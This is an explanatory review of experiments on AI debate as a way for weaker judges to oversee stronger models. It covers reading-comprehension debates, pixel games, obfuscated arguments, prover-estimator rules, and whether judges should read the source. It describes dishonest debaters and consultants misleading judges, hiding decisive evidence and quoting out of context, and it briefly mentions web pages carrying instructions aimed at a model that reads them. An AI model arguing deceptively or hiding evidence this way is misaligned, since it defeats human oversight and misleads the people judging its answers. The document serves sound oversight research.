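The early experiments with text were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write a convincing argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the full text did no better with the two arguments than without them. Because the arguments did not respond to each other, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn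 Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but this did not help the judges either.

Michael and colleagues got the first clear gain on a reading task in 2023. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and let the debates run for as long as the judge found them useful. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancies (p = 0.04). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that the 2023 team attributed the difference from earlier results to the length, flexibility and interactivity of its debates. The gain disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

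The table shows these results alongside those of the next three experiments. All of them used QuALITY and withheld the story from the judge. The models are again long out of date.

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
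| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Claude 2, trained | Claude 2, trained | 67% | Not measured | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | Not measured | 68% | 77% |

GPT-4 failed as a debater in 2023 largely because of how it used evidence. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. It was also less able to mislead judges. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, it fooled them 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

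Radhakrishnan trained the debaters and the judge together. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no debate stayed at about 67%. That baseline is well above chance, so the judge could guess many answers from the question alone. He found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

Khan and colleagues did find one. They didn't train their debaters. For each speech, they had the model write up to 16 drafts and used a second model, which couldn't see the story, to choose the most persuasive. The more persuasive the debaters became, the more accurate the judges were. With consultants it was the other way round, because the selection helped those defending wrong answers most. To measure how far a debate makes up for not having read the story, they calculated

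share of the gap recovered = (accuracy after debate − accuracy without help) ÷ (accuracy with the story − accuracy without help)

and got about 60% for debate. The comparison with consultancy is less impressive than the table suggests. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the LLM judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The 54% in the table therefore mostly measures gullibility. It is also the figure that Quanta Magazine gave for judges "without debate"; with no help at all, they scored 48%.

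Arnesen and colleagues therefore first trained their judge on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments, so that it no longer agreed with whoever was speaking. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to win debates against itself. The judge became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, and the trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Models trained as consultants became more repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

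Two further kinds of consultancy help explain why debate improves accuracy. When the judge read a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two verdicts, accuracy rose from 68% to 72%. When the judge read both consultants side by side, it rose to 75%. Debate, in which each side could answer the other, reached 77%. So most of the improvement came from hearing a case for both answers, and at most two points came from rebuttal. Debates with one speech per side did as well as those with two.

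This fits the idea that each debater supplies what the other leaves out, but B will look for the dropout table even without hearing A's speech, as long as its goal is to find evidence against the claim. These results suggest that a team could run two advocates in parallel, with no exchange between them, and keep most of the benefit.

### A fairer pixel experiment in 2026

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, but not with a consultant that names a digit and reveals the pixels that best support it. Researchers added this comparison when they rebuilt the experiment in 2026. They divided each image into 36 cells and revealed four of them. One agent chose all four in consultancy, while in debate an opponent chose two of the four to make the first agent's answer look wrong. The researchers mainly measured how often the first agent's answer was correct.

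The experiments used six image sets, some of them altered to make the classes harder to tell apart. When the judge had learned only from random cells and could not adapt, consultancy got worse as the agent got better at choosing cells. The loss ranged from 3.1 percentage points on ordinary digits to 22.8 on altered ones, because the consultant had found unusual selections that fooled the judge. Debate held steady, and with agents at full strength it beat consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But it was hardly better than showing the judge many random selections and averaging its verdicts. When both sides were equally strong, debate's largest gain over that method was 2.9 points.

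The researchers then trained a separate judge for each arrangement, using the selections that arrangement produced, and let it see the first agent's answer. The advantage of debate disappeared. On ordinary digits, the consultant's answer was right 94.4% of the time, while two-turn debates gave 93.4% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. Four-turn debates did worse, at 88% to 89%. On altered pictures of clothing, consultancy reached 75.5% and two-turn debates 75.4% to 76.2%. The trained judges mostly believed the answer they were given but rated it lower when the cells exposed a lie, which was enough to keep the consultant honest.

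Arnesen and colleagues also trained their judge, and debate still beat ordinary consultancy by nine points. This may be partly because their consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The image consultant chose its own answer, as in Roger's open consultancy, and did best to choose one that the evidence would support. An opponent's search should also help more in a long document than in a small image, because a few random cells reveal a good deal about a picture, while a few random lines from the trial report would almost certainly miss the dropout table. The image agents couldn't argue, so the experiment doesn't test whether arguments help.

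An off-the-shelf LLM judge is probably more like the judge that could not adapt, and with that judge the opponent did protect against manipulation. With a trained judge, it is less clear that a second debater is worth adding.

The image experiments also showed a problem with letting both agents choose their answers. If the first agent's answer was strong, the second often did best to choose the same one. The game was then a draw whatever they revealed, so neither had any reason to pick informative cells. A judge that saw only the cells was right about 58% of the time on ordinary digits, roughly the same as with cells chosen at random. Assigning the agents opposite sides avoids this, as does having the second agent name its answer only after all the cells are visible. The researchers recommend the second method when assigning sides isn't practical.

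### How the evidence gets lost

The most common failure is that the honest debater overlooks the passage that would have won, as happened in the second trial debate. Michael and colleagues read the debates between people in which the judge had chosen wrongly. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument (a debate could have several faults). Khan and colleagues reviewed their LLM debates in the same way and found that the honest debater had chosen quotes poorly in 67% of the wrong verdicts. Often the debater didn't use a sentence in the story that plainly proved the answer, or repeated an old quote instead of looking for a new one.

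In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, and 74% after LLM ones, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues expect greater skill to improve debates, because the honest debater will overlook less evidence, but to make consultancies worse, because the consultant will hide it better. The problem with consultancy also matters outside the laboratory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

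Quotes can also mislead when taken out of context. If the trial report contains the sentence "We found no evidence that the drug reduced pain in older patients", the words "the drug reduced pain in older patients" will pass as a verified quote. If the opponent notices, it can correct this by quoting the whole sentence, which uses some of its limited space.

Subtler cases are harder to repair. Arnesen and colleagues include a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. The two possible answers are missionary work and making money. One debater quotes a woman who looks forward to having as many babies as they like on a new planet. The other quotes a grandfather boasting of the fortune he has made. Both quotes are genuine, but neither gives the reason for the journey. A judge who hasn't read the story can see that the evidence is weak on both sides, but can't tell whether the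 story contains anything better.

Some evidence is spread too thinly to quote. If the trial report had no dropout table and only mentioned one or two lost patients in each of 30 monthly summaries, no single quote would show the pattern. B would have to state the total in its own words, and the judge would have to trust that total or wait to see whether A disputed it. Khan and colleagues, who tested debate on questions about short stories, judged that in 26% of the wrong verdicts after debate the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and that in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text. They leave open how well debate would work with a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

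Verified quotes also make QuALITY a favourable test for debate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that if debaters could not prove what the text contained, the dishonest one could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In all these cases the decisive passages exist, and a better debater could have found them or added them up. Other arguments have a flaw that neither debater can locate. In the prime-counting game from 2018, Bob could always tell which half of the range Alice had miscounted, because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

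The standard example, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, is a debate about whether a very large number is prime. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the number isn't prime, because quick tests can prove this without finding a factor. But the rules require it to say which claim is false, and for that it would have to find the factor, which is far beyond any known method if the number is large enough. If it guesses, it will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

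Something like the obfuscated-arguments problem could happen with documents. A debater might have good reason to think a trial's result is wrong, say because two later trials failed to reproduce it, but be unable to find the mistake among hundreds of steps in the statistical analysis. A judge who expects an honest debater to point to the error will then side with the wrong debater.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the rules. One debater, the prover, still breaks the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low.

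In the prime example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. Together, these estimates imply that about one claim is false, as expected if the number isn't prime. To show that an estimate is wrong, the prover would have to know which range contains the factor, and neither it nor the estimator has enough computing power to find out. The prover can therefore no longer win the debate by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

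According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the guarantee is that an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest one's, under certain stability assumptions. Roughly, these require that small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer. An argument of a hundred steps may fail this requirement if every step has to hold. If the steps are independent, lowering each one from certainty to 99% leaves only a 37% chance that they all hold. The guarantee is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and none of the experiments with hidden stories or images used this protocol.

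## Who should read contested evidence

In the experiments with stories and images, researchers hid the source from the judge to see what the debaters could reveal about it. A team that needs a real verdict can usually choose who reads the trial report. The choice is fairly easy when everyone trusts the report and much harder when the two sides dispute its value as evidence.

### Reasons to leave the reading to the debaters

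The trial report fits into any current model's input, but some sources are too long for the judge. The file a company submits to get a drug approved can run to tens of thousands of pages. Having a judge read all of it for every verdict is expensive and may help the judge little. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, found that when a judge assessed summaries of long documents, showing it the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

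A source can also distract the judge. The same researchers asked a judge to find errors in translations from English into German and Russian. When the judge could see the English original, the share of errors it found fell by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. The researchers think the judge started comparing meanings and paid less attention to the quality of the German and Russian.

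The source may also bias the judge. The abstract of the trial report presents the drug favourably, and a web page can contain instructions aimed at any model that reads it. A judge who sees such text only when a debater quotes it also hears from an opponent with a reason to object. This is at best a partial defence, because the debaters have read the same page and its instructions may influence them too.

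Keeping the judge from reading the report also lets researchers measure how much the debaters help. A judge that has read the report may reach the right verdict without them, but when the judge is blind, any accuracy above the blind baseline must come from the debaters. A team that only wants correct verdicts doesn't need this measurement and gains nothing from making its judge's job harder.

### Reasons to let the judge read

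A blind judge sees only what the debaters select. In the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, every judge did better reading the article than reading two models' arguments about it. An informed judge can notice the dropout table even if B overlooks it, and look up the rest of the sentence when a quotation seems oddly cut.

A judge that reads the documents can also check where a quotation comes from. Suppose debater B quotes a blog post claiming that half the patients left the trial. A program finds those words in the post and marks the quote as verified, although the post gives no source and the trial report has different figures. A judge with both documents can detect these problems, but a judge with only the transcript depends on debater A to point them out.

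To test how much access to the source document helps a judge, Kumar and colleagues changed only what the judge saw. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The three judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, yet every judge did far better with the document than any judge did without it. A team whose judge can't see the document should therefore provide it before paying for a better model.

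Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. On a set of news summaries, a blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. A judge that could read the article wrongly flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, though it found slightly fewer of the errors. A blind judge told to look for mistakes evidently treats anything it can't confirm as a mistake.

Those complaints make answers worse if a system acts on them. In another test, a judge commented on answers that had to meet requirements such as a word limit. The model that wrote the answers then revised them, and a program checked the result. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. They met 70% after revision with comments from a judge that saw only the answers, and 87% when the model was told to revise without any comments. That judge had unusually little information, since it couldn't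 see even the task. When the researchers showed it the user's request but hid the detailed requirements, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points on a smaller set of answers.

### Disputes that a quotation cannot settle

All these tests treat the source as correct, so the judge only has to decide whether a sentence agrees with it. This is the easiest kind of dispute to settle. If A says the report mentions no dropouts, B can settle the matter by quoting the table that lists them.

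Disputes about reliability don't end this way, because the evidence that would settle them is often outside the document. Researchers rarely write in a report that their staff recorded side effects carelessly. B can quote a critic who says so, but A can then question the critic, and the judge has to assess two sources instead of one. The judge also learns less from A's silence. If the answer to the criticism is in hospital records that neither debater has read, the judge can't conclude anything from A's failure to give it.

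A simple calculation shows how much depends on reliability. Suppose a source is right about yes-or-no questions with probability r, is equally likely to err in either direction, and the judge has no view beforehand. After the source says yes, the judge should believe yes with probability r. A perfectly accurate quotation from a source with r = 0.5 is worthless. If two independent sources disagree, with the first saying yes and the second no, then

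odds of yes = [r₁ ÷ (1 − r₁)] ÷ [r₂ ÷ (1 − r₂)]

With r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.6, the odds of yes are 6 to 1, so the judge should be about 86% sure of yes. A judge who can't tell the sources apart and gives each the same reliability will be only 50% sure.

*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a fact-checking system built on a single model assessed the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. The system rejected the claim because one source gave the figure as 36%. That figure was for 2008, and the system had also retrieved a newer source that gave 52%. Both figures would pass as verified quotes, so the judge needs the dates to choose between them.

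Their system, DebateCV, gives the same evidence to two debaters, one defending the claim and one attacking it. A third model, the moderator, decides when to stop and gives the verdict. He and colleagues report that it improved accuracy over earlier methods by 3.0% with evidence used by human fact-checkers, and by 1.8% with evidence retrieved by a program. They tested it on 500 claims, so if these are percentage points, the smaller gain is nine claims. The gains can't be credited to debate alone, because they had also trained the moderator on synthetic debates to address its trouble with complex claims.

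Disputes about meaning are also hard to narrow to something the judge can check, which the 2018 proposal relied on. Once A and B agree on the dropout figures, the judge still has to decide how much the missing patients could have changed the result, and that takes statistical judgment. The full report may help, since its methods section may describe how the researchers handled missing data. But reading it doesn't give the judge the statistical knowledge needed, and a debater who explains the method clearly might help more than another ten pages of the report.

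### How much of the source the judge needs

If the whole source is too long, part of it may be enough. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers, each written from a few retrieved passages. For every claim in an answer, they gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to it. These sentences made up 11% of the source on average. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source.

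Despite the 98%, the test did not meet the researchers' criterion for success. They had committed beforehand to counting it a success only if false alarms didn't rise, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. In the opposite test, the judge received everything except those nearest sentences. It still found 87.0% of the errors, but false alarms nearly tripled. So the nearest sentences mattered more for clearing correct statements than for spotting errors. If the one passage that supports a true claim is missing from the selection, the judge is likely to call the claim unsupported.

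These recall figures also depend on a small model that decided whether a complaint matched an error people had marked. With this method, on a larger sample from the same collection, giving the judge the source raised recall by 26 percentage points. A stricter method, based on overlapping quotations, showed no gain because it already credited the blind judge with 95% of the errors. The comparison of 1,100 claims doesn't have this problem, since the judge only had to say whether each claim was supported.

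Irrelevant documents did little harm when the right one was also there. The judge found 92.3% of the errors when given only the true source, and 87.3% when given ten unrelated documents as well. Replacing the right passages with another question's did much more harm. False alarms rose to 20.9 per error-free answer, from 12.4 for the blind judge. The judge did find more errors than it had blind, 76.1% against 60.7%, but it flagged so much more text that some of the flags were bound to land on real errors.

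A correct document can still mislead a judge that uses it for the wrong purpose. On the news summaries, giving the judge the original article raised its precision (the share of its complaints that are justified), but adding a good human-written summary undid 82% of that gain. The judge apparently treated the human summary as a template and flagged accurate sentences that were missing from it. A reference answer did help on questions with a single correct answer. A debater who shows the judge one expert's reading of the trial could cause the same problem as the human summary, if the judge then marks down every other reasonable reading.

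The format of the evidence also affects how well a judge performs. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and made the judge cite one for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, but recall also fell by half a point. When they asked the judge to restate a long document in its own words before judging, its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. It seems better to give a judge the original sentences than a digest of them.

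Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running the tests, and ran 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard they had set, 50 went in the predicted direction, and three clearly went the opposite way. The predictions come from a theory of control systems, which holds that a controller that sees only the outcome, and not what disturbed it, can never fully succeed. Most of the numerical predictions failed, including those about which questions the source would help with most, but the gap between blind and informed judges held up across several collections and all three judges. The 11% result, however, comes from a single run with one judge. The researchers also stored the predictions privately, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they were written, though the number of failures suggests that the list wasn't edited afterwards.

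### Can debaters choose the right tenth?

A neutral procedure picked the 11%, but each debater will look for the passages that help it win.

That can be an advantage. The errors in Kumar and colleagues' answers mostly concern facts that the source states in similar words, so the nearest sentences are the ones to check. For the claim that the drug works, the nearest sentences in the trial report would come from the abstract. The dropout table mentions neither benefit nor improvement, so a search for similar wording could easily miss it. B would look for it because it hurts A's case. A search program costs less to run and won't leave out a passage to help one side, so it suits cases where the decisive passage resembles the claim. A motivated opponent should do better when the passage undermines the claim only indirectly.

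The record so far is mixed. In the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest side had often chosen its quotes poorly. Two debaters built on the same model may also overlook the same page, and then having an opponent doesn't help. Debaters also usually get to show much less than a tenth of the text. Under Michael and colleagues' limit, quoting 11% of a story would take six rounds.

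The 11% shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from short passages, where it amounts to a handful of sentences. The same share of a 300-page file is about 33 pages, and the relevant part might be one footnote or a pattern scattered over the whole file.

Debaters are useful for finding passages, but it is risky to let them decide how much of each passage the judge sees. A program can extend every quotation to the full paragraph or table it came from and add the document's title, date and author. It can also add passages from a neutral search. The judge then sees the context of each quotation without having to ask a debater for it.

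### When a few fact-checks make things worse

A compromise that takes less work is to let a blind judge check a few statements against the source. An experiment from April 2026 found that allowing a few checks was worse than allowing none.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, so no model could answer the 106 questions about them from general knowledge. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposing answers over three rounds. The judge, which had not read it, was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Before deciding, the judge could ask another copy of Llama 3.3 70B whether the description supported a particular statement. It could do this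 a limited number of times, and the reply could be "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which is based on 39.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not measured |

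In numbers of debates, the larger judge went from about 6 wrong verdicts to 30 when it could ask two questions.

The cases that went from right to wrong fell into two groups. In about 60% of those with the larger judge, the judge had checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker had rejected it. One question was whether an institution had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text included the payment but didn't mention any dispute, so the correct answer was "not addressed". The checker answered "no", and the honest debater's case lost credit even though only the words "without dispute" were unsupported.

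The other mistake was more common with the small judge, accounting for about 80% of the cases. The judge checked something the dishonest debater had said that was true but beside the point. The checker confirmed it, and the judge took this as a sign that the whole argument was sound. In the trial debate, a judge with one question might ask whether patients who finished the treatment really improved more than those on placebo. The report would confirm that they did, which would make A's case look stronger, even though B never denied this and the dispute was about the patients who didn't finish.

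The first problem comes partly from the set-up, and a more careful checker would avoid some of it. The second is harder to dismiss because the checks worked as intended. The stronger judge was less prone to it, and today's judges are considerably stronger than either of these two. People make the same mistake, though, so it may not disappear entirely.

The experiment provides less evidence about generous access. Finding no wrong verdicts in 39 debates is weak evidence, because there would be a 12% chance of that result if the true rate of wrong verdicts were still 5.3%, and a nearly even chance if it were 1.9%. So the figures don't show that 20 checks are better than none. The larger judge also did so well without checks that it could have become much worse but only slightly better. The same model wrote the continents, the questions and the answer key, and the questions were supposed to involve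 some real uncertainty, so a few of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible.

There was also no informed judge for comparison, although each one-page description would have fitted into the judge's input. Rationing yes-or-no questions makes little sense for a source that short. With a longer source, it is probably better to show the judge the passage itself, not just a "yes" or "no", and to use the checks on statements that the two sides dispute.

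### Bad sources and rival readings

The fictional continents had one authoritative text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave debaters a pool of web sources that contradicted each other and, by design, included misinformation. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false, and both could cite the sources. The human judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, couldn't read the sources but could question the debaters over three rounds.

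Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. After a consultancy with an assigned answer, they were right 60.0% of the time, down slightly from 61.4%. The difference between debate and consultancy was 15 percentage points for judges with mainstream views, but under 5 points and not statistically significant for sceptics. Consultancy was harmful mainly because judges gave up correct beliefs. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, about half of them changed their minds.

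Debate therefore helped even though the dishonest side had documents to cite. The seven-point improvement is modest, though, and judges were still wrong in three of every ten cases. The 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them to judge the debates, partly for the thoughtfulness of their earlier work. The debate judges were therefore a better and more practised group, which makes the comparison less fair. Their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher, so the selection may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

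The experiment also shows that a citation can prove little. In some versions, the researchers told an LLM judge to treat evidence as verified if it came with a web address, although misleading pages have addresses too. They had also used GPT-4o to expand the short search results into longer texts for the debaters to cite. They took care to keep these texts faithful to the originals, but a quotation could match the expanded text without appearing in that form on the original page.

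LLM judges did about as well as people. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a human participant's background and beliefs and told it to judge as that person would, its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79%. In tests of LLM judges on about 180 claims about climate change, as with COVID-19, consultants arguing for wrong answers sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debates gave steadier results. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge could do well just by agreeing with them. No judge, human or model, had access to the sources in either part of the study. The results show that debate works better than a single advocate when the sources conflict, but not that judges should be kept from reading those sources.

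Liu and colleagues used detective stories to study rival readings of agreed facts. They kept the opening speeches, which set out the story, the same in every version, so the rhetorical tricks that changed people's verdicts altered only the arguments about the facts. If both sides have the same evidence and the judge hears it only from them, the more skilful presentation can decide the case.

Of the 242 participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive or opportunity. Participants who noticed which side was using the tricks were also less likely to side with it (48% against 63%), but only 30% noticed. These are only correlations, since people who reason well may notice both the evidence and the tricks. Still, they suggest that directing a judge to the underlying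 facts might help, which is easier if the judge can look at them.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may reflect differences between the stories rather than an effect of speaking order. The study used only four mystery stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two in which it spoke first may have been easier. A team with an LLM judge can settle such a question by swapping the order, as Khan and colleagues did.

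Policy questions combine all these difficulties. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed having LLMs judge debates about policy. The two sides would dispute which studies to believe as well as what follows from them. There is also no answer key like the one Rahman and colleagues had, so nobody could directly measure how often the judge was right. Before relying on its verdicts, one would at least want to see how it does on older policy questions whose outcome is now clear.

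### Matching the arrangement to the case

A middle option between a blind judge and one that reads everything is to show the judge only the passages that either side has quoted or challenged, with their context and origin, plus any that a neutral search has added. This keeps the judge's reading short, but the judge won't see the dropout table if both the debaters and the search miss it. None of the experiments above tested this whole arrangement, so a team should compare it with a fully informed judge on documents short enough to allow both.

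| Situation | Who should read the source | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The source is short and trusted, and the question is what it says | The judge only | The judge overlooks a detail such as the dropout table |
| The source is short, but the two sides dispute what it means | Both the debaters and the judge, if this beats the judge working alone | Skilful argument leads the judge away from a correct reading |
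| The source is too long for the judge, and a few passages should settle the question | The debaters, with the judge reading the disputed passages in context | Neither debater finds the decisive passage |
| Several sources conflict, or one may be unreliable | Both if the sources are short; otherwise the judge reads the disputed passages with their dates, authors and methods | The evidence about reliability lies outside all the sources |
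| The evidence is a pattern spread over a long source | The debaters, with the judge reading a sample of the passages behind any total they give | The sample is unrepresentative, or the judge accepts a wrong total |
| The judge may not see the source, for example because it is confidential | The debaters only, with verified quotes if the rules allow them | The judge can't detect an omission that both sides share |
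| The aim is to measure what debaters add | The debaters only, with blind and informed judges as baselines | The result says little about cases where the judge could simply read |

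## Whether debate helps a judge who already has the evidence

An informed judge already has the facts, so debaters can help it only by pointing out something it could have seen for itself. This can help a lot when a flaw is hard to find but easy to check.

Suppose a model writes a program that counts the days between two dates, and the program goes wrong only when the period includes 29 February. A judge reading the code may well miss this. If a critic names two dates that trigger the bug, the judge can work through the code with them and see that the total is wrong. The critic doesn't help a judge that would have found the bug anyway, and a judge that can't follow the code has to trust the critic.

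The experiments with hidden stories don't show whether debate helps a judge who already has the evidence, because the debaters helped mostly by finding and quoting text. The 2024 comparison included tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge and found little or no benefit. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, and their titles seem to contradict each other: *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues.

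### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a problem and then criticize its own answer in a separate role. A weaker model from the same developer, which saw both the problem and the answer, decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

The 976 code problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of programming-competition tasks. The 120 logic puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

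Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 for "correct" verdicts and its F1 for "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 for "incorrect" combines the share of answers marked "incorrect" that really are incorrect with the share of all incorrect answers that the judge caught. The F1 for "correct" works the same way. Because macro-F1 averages the two, a judge can't score well by approving everything.

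| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Judge did its own checking (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
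| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts and, for code, only a sample of them. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better after consultancy, and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

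Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to approve fewer wrong answers. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. A proposer defending its own work had made the judge more likely to approve it, whether or not the work was good. The critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program failed or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule.

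The researchers also had each judge read the problem and the answer without any speeches, which is the relevant baseline for someone choosing between debate and direct judging. Debate scored 15 to 19 points above this baseline on the three successful pairings and at most one point above it on the other two, so its advantage on those three doesn't come from consultants misleading the judge.

The results were less encouraging on the mathematics problems that the team added in June 2026. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.69 after debate and 0.64 without speeches. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 without speeches. The small Qwen judge scored five points lower after debate than when it judged directly.

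Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique therefore uses less compute and still produces the whole gain.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check.

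Debate can fail even when the critic is better at checking answers than at producing them. Every debater in the study had this advantage, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but being right 76% to 91% of the time when checking an answer. In the two failed pairings, however, the judge could already classify the answers about as well as the critic, so it had nothing to learn from the critic.

The judges in those pairings also checked less once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict after consultancy, it had usually derived the answer itself. After a debate, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

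The evidence for these conditions is thin. Both held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the results can't show whether either one matters without the other. Two pairings picked at random from the five would be the two failures one time in ten, so finding one property that matches the split is weak evidence, especially if the researchers considered several. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and add that the logic puzzles were much harder than the code problems, so the successes may reflect more general differences in ability.

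The first condition also means that a team that trusted the critic would gain little from the debate, because in the successful pairings the judges' scores after debate were within three points of the critic's own. The researchers suspect that their judges often rubber-stamped the critic. On code, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong, though problems the critic gets wrong are presumably harder for the judge too.

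A team that doesn't trust the critic needs to know whether the judge can resist a critic that is trying to win. This experiment didn't test that, because it had no such critic.

### Is it still a debate?

When the results appeared, Julian Michael objected that the setup looked more like an elaborate grading procedure than an adversarial debate. The critic reasons privately and decides whether it agrees with the answer, and both debaters can then read why it took that position. He thought that research on supervising stronger models should test the adversarial case, and that otherwise researchers are only trying out different ways of arranging calls to a model.

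The researchers agreed that their format was cooperative and said this was intentional. They want to train models on it with a mixed reward. If the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose if they are wrong and receive nothing if they are right. The researchers also plan to train models on the ordinary zero-sum game, and Michael's objection stands until they do.

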